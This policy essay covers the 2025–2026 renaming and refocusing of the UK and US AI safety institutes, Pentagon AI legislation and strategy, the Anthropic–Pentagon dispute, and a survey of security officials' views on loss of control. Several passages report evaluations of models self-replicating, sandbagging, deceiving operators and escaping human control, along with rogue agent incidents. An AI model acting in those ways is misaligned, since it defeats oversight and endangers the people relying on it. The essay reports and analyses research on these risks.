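Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute in November 2023. Ministers set out four areas for testing in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

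- **Misuse:** whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, make biological or chemical weapons, or spread disinformation.
- **Social harms:** biased output, discrimination, invasion of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy.
- **Safeguards:** whether a determined user can break the protections built into a model.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

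The same paper put both "safety and security" within the institute's scope, so security was not a new subject in 2025.

Kyle, a minister in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defense and foreign policy officials. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UK AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle also said that UK AISI's work "won't change".

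Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which had made social harms one of four areas for testing, or with a grants program described in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, which invited proposals on fake images and misinformation. Kyle said that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. The government was therefore still working on the subject, but had taken it away from the team that companies allowed to test their models before release.

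The Munich press release addressed a security audience, and every example in it involved a person using AI to do harm. Kyle raised loss of control only with the members of Parliament who oversaw the institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He said the country must not ignore these risks.

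### Lutnick's list of tasks

Lutnick announced the American change on June 3, 2025, in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". Paulo Carvao of Harvard found the language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation (Carvao, 2025).

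CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that helps industry agree on technical standards. Lutnick asked it to write guidelines for securing AI systems, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would develop its methods with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments.

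Much of the list was about other countries. CAISI would compare American and adversary AI systems, study the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. It would look for back doors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

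The word "demonstrable" puts loss of control at a disadvantage. Testers can show that a model breaks into a practice network or gives good advice about a pathogen. They can also show that a model can copy itself, but the most convincing demonstration of loss of control would be an accident. Biden had asked the same office to test for autonomy, but Lutnick's list doesn't mention it. The words "such as" leave room for it, and Lutnick said that CAISI would look for threats in American systems too. But he mentioned hidden malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' models, although an American model could also hide what it was doing. Critics of the security framing predict this change.

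### Research on loss of control in Britain

UK AISI expanded its work on loss of control after the renaming. Its first new grant program, announced in March 2025 in DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered £5 million in total. One of the program's four priorities was helping people to monitor autonomous systems and intervene. The institute also advertised for researchers on two teams meant "to counter loss of control". The Alignment team studies how to make a system behave as its developers intend, and the Control team studies how to limit the damage if it doesn't.

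In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's Alignment team set out plans to reduce the risk from AI systems that pursue a harmful course by themselves and, in the institute's words, "are not under human control", rather than the risk from criminals. The team believed that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable once AI had passed the level of AGI. It planned to draft "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and look for gaps in them. It would then give those gaps to specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science as problems to solve.

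The AI Security Institute's testers built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote that they had also tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test (Beaumont 2025). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models' success rate on the self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60%, though none had tried to copy itself spontaneously. Models could also complete more than 40% of hour-long software tasks, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The replication tests measure whether a model can copy itself when a tester sets it the task, and are much weaker evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

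The AI Security Institute reported that by February 2026 the Alignment Project, which pools money from the institute and outside partners, had reached £27 million and was funding 60 research projects. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, ministers presented the project as research into "potential loss of control", a subject they had left out in Munich.

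Some of the work on social harms survived too. UK AISI published a study of more than 76,000 people in *Science* on how AI persuades. The institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, but not bias.

The number of models tested is less impressive. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported tests on 16 models. Thirteen months later, Beaumont reported a total of more than 30 and said the institute was testing more systems than ever. Unless the true total was well above 30, the pace of testing had hardly changed. However, he also described deeper tests of alignment and of how models behave when acting autonomously.

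### CAISI after the renaming

Two people familiar with CAISI's work told the AI news site Transformer in July 2026 that it had continued to test frontier models (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). CAISI kept the title "head of AI safety" after its renaming, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, held it. In May 2026, the government had said that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, TechTarget's *News brief* reported. The Commerce Department then removed the page about the agreements with these companies from its website without explanation.

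CAISI's publications reflected Lutnick's priorities more visibly. In late 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In its best-known evaluation after the renaming, from September 2025, CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. It concluded that the Chinese models performed worse and that attackers could more easily hijack agents built on them. Hijacking is a security problem, but it differs from loss of control, in which nobody controls the agent.

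In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Outsiders can still look for its influence in the documents companies publish with new models. Transformer checked those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. But companies choose what to publish, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

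In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. CAISI tested Mythos and Fable shortly before the government restricted them, but Transformer concluded that the results had little effect on the decision.

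By October the administration had renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics feared the White House would alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the office prominence and money.

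| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, plus a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total staff |
| Loss of control | Research teams, tests and grants | Absent from the 2025 list of tasks |
| Publication of tests | Continuing, with sensitive results withheld | Stopped in June 2026 |
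| Place in government | The Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, with staff asked to report informally to the White House |

Transformer estimated that UK AISI's budget was almost six times CAISI's, counting half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years. ABC News left out the loan and estimated that UK AISI's budget was about eight times as large.

### Whether the label protected the research

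In Britain, research on loss of control was in no obvious danger before Kyle renamed the institute. Ilott and Leung, who ran the institute in 2024, wrote that it had already built tests for autonomous agents and that the government planned to give it a basis in law. Labour had also kept the institute after the Conservatives founded it. The new name may still have helped the research grow.

The American case is a better test, because Trump's officials disliked what they associated with "safety". They could have closed the institute, but they kept it, with the same budget and parent agency. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed this as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credited support from lawmakers in both parties, industry groups and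 the public. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the security label was only part of the reason the institute survived. A single office to deal with was also useful to AI companies, and Lutnick promised them one in the same statement.

CAISI survived and kept its testers, but its public mandate no longer included loss of control, and a year later the testers lost the right to publish. Some of them may still be studying loss of control, but if so, the public and most researchers cannot use the results.

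Some changes were common to both countries and probably came from treating AI as a security matter. Both governments made the risks of weapons and cyberattacks their top priorities and tied their institutes more closely to defense and intelligence bodies. Kyle dropped bias and free speech from his institute's work, and Lutnick attacked "censorship". Kyle also used some of the language of rivalry, telling Parliament that democracies must rally to "maintain our leadership in AI".

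The larger differences come from the two governments. Britain was already spending heavily in 2023, when ministers claimed to be investing more in AI safety than any other nation, and CAISI's annual appropriation did not change when it was renamed. British ministers left their institute's scientists free to define loss of control as a security problem and to publish on it, while the White House fired one CAISI director and suppressed the office's reports. Britain may also find it easier to sponsor research that embarrasses leading AI companies because it has few of its own. Two countries are too few to separate these causes cleanly, but the security label alone clearly doesn't determine what happens to an institute.

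In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI. The same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. AI agents had broken into several organizations by then, so the incidents may explain the money better than the institute's name, which was chosen 20 months earlier. An incident also came up in Congress's discussion of funding for CAISI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said CAISI would need closer to $100 million, and pointed to a "loss of control at OpenAI" that the company had disclosed that week.

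Legal authority has been harder to get. In July 2026 UK AISI still had no direct regulatory powers and could test companies' models only if they agreed. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would help to protect organizations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticized the plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

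### Secrets, critics and foreign partners

Defenders of the security label value the access to secrets it brings. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to know which steps were difficult in real weapons programs, and governments classify much of that. The 2023 founding paper had already argued that only governments can run such tests. Beaumont came to UK AISI from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer, and he reported exercises with national security partners to prepare for crises. The renaming strengthened ties that already existed. People from the national security world had advised the institute's predecessor in 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

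Some civil society groups objected to the same ties. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that Britain would concentrate on using frontier AI in defense and national security, where the models' vulnerabilities could make the country less safe. One critic in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's scope, and feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. He was right about bias, but the persuasion study suggests that he was too pessimistic about the other harms. AI Now's prediction has been less accurate, since UK AISI's published work has mostly been about measuring and reducing risks.

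Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) also complained about the institute. It had asked for a meeting in July 2026 while studying AI's effects on business and work. The institute took almost two months to respond, then offered a date during a recess, when the committee's members would be away. The committee told the director that it did not expect this of a public body. The cause may have been only bad scheduling, but outsiders depend on such meetings when an institute cannot publish everything it finds.

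The institutes' international network was renamed too. Ten institutes had formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ilott and Leung hoped it would help governments agree on dangerous capabilities and respond together. They cited the ability to evade human oversight as one such capability, which 28 international partners had singled out at a summit in Seoul. By December 2025 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presented the name as a commitment to rigorous evidence. It also let members avoid choosing between "safety" and "security". They were still meeting in early 2026 and comparing evaluation methods, which is useful but less ambitious than agreeing on red lines. Lutnick had told the American member to resist foreign regulation and ensure that the United States dominated international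 standards, which probably made such an agreement harder.

Britain felt the effects in September 2026, when Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Three months earlier, a minister had boasted to the House of Lords that UK AISI was among a handful of organizations to see Mythos and Fable before their release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. By October 12 Narayan had announced that his government had worked with the White House to keep this access and that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But once the American government treats a frontier model as a national security matter, even a close ally whose own institute is a security body needs American permission to test it.

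## What the Pentagon did with the argument, 2025–2026

The British and American institutes test frontier models. The Pentagon also buys and uses them, so an official there who accepts a warning about loss of control may have to delay something the department wants. Advocates of the security framing have wanted to reach Pentagon officials from the start. The Pentagon's actions in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of how it received their argument than polite interest at a briefing would be.

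### The committee that Congress ordered

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes their spending. Legislators like to attach other proposals to it because it nearly always passes. *S. 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, would have made the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress put a very similar committee, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, into the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

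The new name is vaguer, but the members are high-ranking. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead the committee, and the second-in-command of each military service would sit on it. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set it up. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's jobs as developing policies for adopting AI, assessing where the technology is going, and analyzing its risks and what adversaries are doing with it. Mitre had asked senators for roughly this kind of planning nine months before the act passed. As with his five problems, the members can concentrate on whichever part of the list they prefer.

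The Institute for Law & AI warned that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise". Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and required only that it meet every three months and report to the relevant congressional committees by January 31, 2027. If it started on time, it might meet three or four times before then. That report is the first thing Congress required it to produce, so it is too early to judge whether the committee has thought hard about AI systems that resist being shut down. The report will go to a new Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

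Another section of the same act may matter more. In it, Congress told the Pentagon to form a team, under its chief digital and AI officer, to write a framework for assessing AI models across the department. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles, adopted in 2020, is that people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so the team could include loss of control in the framework.

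AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for forming the team and June 2027 for the framework. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team must then assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and will disband by 2030. Congress also ordered a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where the Pentagon can train and try out models.

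Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had welcomed CAISI's survival, says it helped keep the assessment team in the bill during negotiations between the House and Senate. It also supported the steering committee, arguing that preparing for future risks takes leadership now. The claim is modest, though lobbyists have an obvious interest in taking credit. If it is accurate, a small civilian group helped get oversight of military AI into a law that covers hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

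Other parts of the act dealt with more familiar dangers. According to Lawfare, AI suppliers will have to meet new cyber and physical security standards, and the NSA must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments.

### The act for fiscal 2027

In 2026 both armed services committees combined new checks on AI with orders to use more of it. The House committee's bill, which it approved on June 4, would create a program to report and fix AI incidents across the department. It would also create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the committee also wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to AI that plans missions and selects targets.

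The Senate Armed Services Committee's rules for autonomous weapons would require human judgment and make people ultimately responsible. But Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee also largely endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. In its own summary, the committee highlights permission for a new military command for robots and autonomous systems.

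Some House members raised the more speculative dangers. In June, a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have required the chief digital and AI officer to prepare the department for AGI. Another listed risks from varying levels of autonomy, including AI that picks targets without meaningful human control. Both show that the subject had reached ordinary defense legislation, though any member can propose an amendment.

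The House passed its bill on July 22 by a narrow, largely party-line vote. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had refused to begin debate on the Senate's version, partly because of the war with Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for safety and legal protections in the final text.

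By December 4 the two chambers' leaders had nearly finished that text but had not released it, so the fate of the provisions on military AI was unknown. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they had agreed to attach three bills that would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the momentum to a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, although critics of the security framing would expect the China measures to attract the most energy. Chip controls, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also recommended, differ from a crash program because they slow a rival without speeding anyone up.

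### "Imperfect alignment"

In January 2026, a few weeks after Congress ordered the Pentagon to study advanced AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to move faster in putting AI to military use. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his AI strategy: "This transformation is a race." He wanted the United States to extend its lead over its adversaries in military AI.

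The strategy set up "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader. The Department of War (2026) required these leaders to show their progress to senior officials every month and to have something for users to try within six months. Every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three of its own projects to follow quickly behind. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) adds that Hegseth wanted staff to experiment with AI models and remove bureaucratic obstacles to using them.

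One sentence in the strategy alarmed people who worry about loss of control. According to Inkstick, Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. If Hegseth used the word that way, he considered imperfect alignment, a main cause of loss of control, and accepted the risk. He made the same choice as the two governments in the earlier example of slow and fast AI programs.

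But managers use "alignment" to mean agreement among offices, plans and budgets. If that is the meaning here, the sentence is a complaint about waiting for everyone to sign off and has nothing to do with machines pursuing the wrong goals. This reading would fit the rest of the strategy, which treats delay, caution and procedure as liabilities, according to a critical account in Inkstick. A third possible meaning is agreement with political values. In a speech about the same policy, Hegseth rejected "equitable AI" and defined responsible AI as truthful, secure and lawful, according to a report on Techdatorom.

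The January sentence alone doesn't show which sense he meant, and the managerial one is at least as plausible as the technical one. By contrast, the White House clearly used the technical sense in December 2026, when it announced that AI companies would monitor the "alignment of models" and explained that the aim was to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The January sentence doesn't prove, as some critics claim, that the Pentagon considered loss of control and dismissed it.

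Hegseth's remarks about testing are better evidence of the department's attitude to caution. According to an official account published by Air University, he listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department would now treat as operational risks, and said that "we are blowing up these barriers". He promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". The chief digital and AI officer had 30 days to devise measures of how fast each project was deploying AI, which would become benchmarks across the department. Delaying a project to investigate odd behavior in a model would worsen its results on those measures.

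### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and often warns about the dangers of AI, was one of the Pentagon's early AI suppliers. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic and three other leading American developers contracts worth up to $200 million each to speed up its adoption of AI.

Anthropic had supplied Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September, the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Anthropic's later court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) quotes its chief executive,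 Dario Amodei, as saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use. He argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On February 27, 2026, a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. On March 4, Hegseth sent the company two formal notices under different procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

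In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on August 27. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin found that Hegseth had punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond. In an internal memorandum, the Pentagon had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level.

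The government had argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to its models after installing them on military systems. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noticed two ways the government had contradicted its claim that Anthropic was a threat. Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology days before he called it a threat, and officials were still discussing sensitive uses of its newer Mythos model.

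On September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on the second designation, ruling two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would add more that would stop Claude from doing work the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

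Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The rest of the government can still buy it.

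Neither of the uses that Anthropic refused is an example of loss of control. Mass surveillance is misuse, and a weapon that picks the wrong target is unreliable. But the case shows that when Pentagon officials thought about a model they could not fully inspect, they feared tampering by a hostile company, which is the kind of threat that security institutions know how to handle. Lin thought Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A hidden restriction added by a developer and a hidden goal that emerged in training would be similarly hard to find, so better methods for examining models would help with both.

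Her finding that Anthropic had no access to installed models is also only partly reassuring, because if a model on a military network misbehaves, the military has to notice and stop it alone.

### What a supplier can refuse

Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for two purposes, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for them. The Pentagon had contracts with three other leading developers. It could also forbid other companies to use Anthropic's products in their military work, a power that ordinary customers lack. Anthropic warned that the designation might cost it billions, far more than the contract was worth.

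Anthropic says it had also given up most of its restrictions before the public fight began. So the military's bargaining power may have mattered most in the quiet negotiations of 2025, when the company was still in good standing. Its later public statements about the two remaining restrictions helped get it blacklisted. Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb similarly counted against him in 1954, though unlike Anthropic, he could not sue the government over a contract.

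Anthropic did keep some power. It maintained both restrictions, and Lin struck down the harsher designation. Officials kept talking to it about Mythos, presumably because the model was unusually capable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic was among the companies discussing safety controls with the White House in December 2026. This suggests that a safety-minded company gets more influence from having a model the government wants than from a signed contract. That has mixed effects on safety, since it gives such a company another reason to stay at the frontier.

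### Who should set the rules

The Pentagon had a serious argument that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic's executives. A commander also needs to know before a battle what his software will do. If each supplier could add its own conditions, the rules of war might vary with the model a unit was using. People who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might not want a different chief executive to have the same veto.

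Amodei agreed that the military must make operational decisions, and said that his exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the punishment. So the disagreement was over whether a company may openly decline certain work and lose only the contract.

The weak point in the Pentagon's argument is the word "lawful". Congress has passed few rules about military AI, and the executive branch interprets them itself, so "any lawful use" can mean any use that the department's lawyers approve. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its commentary on NSPM-11, asked whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and found no settled answer. The best democratic remedy would be legislation, such as the Senate committee's proposed requirement of human judgment. If that became law, a company would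 have less reason to impose a limit of its own.

### The charge of "safety co-option"

The AI Now Institute, which had criticized the renaming of the British institute, argues that people who warn about AI catastrophes have helped to weaken the standards for military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with the engineers of the early nuclear age. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to develop methods for measuring the risks of nuclear power. He suggested a maximum risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and wanted designers to aim far lower. He proposed this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, when the government could easily have justified hurrying.

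Starr thought technologists should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations now do both. In their account, these groups invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks, which makes the danger of falling behind seem large enough to excuse ordinary failures that engineers would never accept in a reactor or an aircraft.

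Khlaaf and Myers West call part of this process "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or military equipment. In AI, the word often refers to alignment or to what a model can do, but a perfectly aligned model could still pick the wrong target. They say that terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" have also lost their strict meanings, so a company can seem to meet defense standards without doing so. They also reject the argument that a model makes fewer mistakes than a person, because models fail in different and less predictable ways.

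If they are right, weaker standards also harm national security, because adversaries can exploit unreliable systems. They argue that standards for military AI are falling and that talk of an arms race and existential risk is responsible. The Pentagon's conduct since they wrote supports the first claim better than the second.

The deadlines show the problem with standards:

| Due | Task | Ordered by |
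|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Services and commands each name at least three AI projects to speed up | Hegseth |
| June 2026 | The model-assessment team forms | Congress |
| July 2026 | Users first try the pace-setting projects | Hegseth |
| June 2027 | The team finishes its assessment framework | Congress |
| 2028 | The team has assessed major AI systems | Congress |

Users were supposed to be trying the most important projects about 11 months before the department had a common framework for judging them. Hegseth's remarks on testing also suggest that the department put speed ahead of assessment. They don't prove that any particular system skipped its safety tests, and the Pentagon has older safety standards to fall back on. NSPM-11 also required reliable and controllable AI that summer. But the department measures the speed of deployment every month and postponed its assessment framework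 until the following year, which makes its preference for speed fairly clear.

The arms race half of the second claim holds up well. Hegseth justified the new pace by describing a race with America's adversaries, and he wanted testing to stop being an obstacle. There is much less evidence that existential risk persuaded him. The reasons he gave were lethality, efficiency and staying ahead, and even if "imperfect alignment" is read in its technical sense, he was dismissing such worries.

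Anthropic fits the thesis only in part. It took a contract meant to speed up military adoption and dropped most of its restrictions, much as Khlaaf and Myers West would expect. But it also argued, as engineers traditionally have, that its product was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Khlaaf and Myers West might reply that a company should not decide how reliable such a system must be either. They agree with the Pentagon on that point, but they would give the decision to legislators and regulators and hold the military to established safety standards.

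Skeptics of the thesis can also reply that the Pentagon would have sped up its adoption of AI anyway. Commercial models were improving quickly, other armed forces could buy or copy them, and Hegseth himself described the race as "fueled by" commercial innovation. He also wanted a more lethal force, which was reason enough to buy AI without any argument about superintelligence. The National Security Commission on AI had been writing about competition with China since 2019. In July 2025, before the steering committee and the January strategy, the department awarded contracts that Mondaq reports were intended "to accelerate" adoption.

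This reply answers well the claim that warnings about existential risk caused the rush, but it is less convincing as a defense of weak testing, because an army can buy quickly and still refuse to field systems that fail tests. Starr's generation argued about acceptable deaths per million while building reactors during an arms race.

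## What security officials say they believe about loss of control

Hegseth's orders show what the Pentagon's leaders wanted in 2026, but the people who work under such orders may believe something else, and few of them can say so in public. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners in confidence about loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports their answers. The median respondent gave a one in three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

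The institute began the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. It wrote the questions early in 2026, with advice from forecasting specialists, and collected answers from April 30 to July 15. It invited 350 people through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished the questionnaire, which had more than 70 questions. Sixteen people answered in interviews and the rest online.

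Of the 111, 87 percent serve or once served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked at the Pentagon, about a third at the State Department, a third in the president's executive office and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. They include retired generals and former under secretaries. The institute counts serving and former officials together, so its figures don't show how many are still in office and able to act on what they believe.

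### How likely they think it is

The median answer was 33 percent, but respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards the two ends. Still, 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

The wording of the question may explain some of the spread in answers. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report it, the question was about AI operating "outside human control", with no minimum amount of harm. Respondents who count a coding assistant wiping a database would give a higher number than those who count only a permanent takeover. Other answers suggest that many had something survivable in mind. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, but most put it lower, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below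 1 percent. In Stix and colleagues' terms, these practitioners seem to expect "deviation" or "bounded" loss of control much more than the "strict" kind.

The institute gives most prominence to another figure, the 61 percent who put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That percentage is based on the 56 people who gave a definite answer about both the risk and their limit. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, about nine put both in the same range, and about 22 put the risk in a lower range. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, call those at or above their limit "a majority of respondents", although they number about 34 out of 111.

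The 61 percent figure is weak evidence of officials' views on loss of control in particular, because the catastrophe in the question could also come from misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The foreword nonetheless presents the figure as a measure of how officials weigh losing control of AI against the benefits of having it.

The institute asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent said less than 1 percent, 24 percent were too unsure to name a limit, and 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted that a race could lead governments to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, and this last group of practitioners said they would tolerate a similar chance of catastrophe.

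### Enemies, accidents and China

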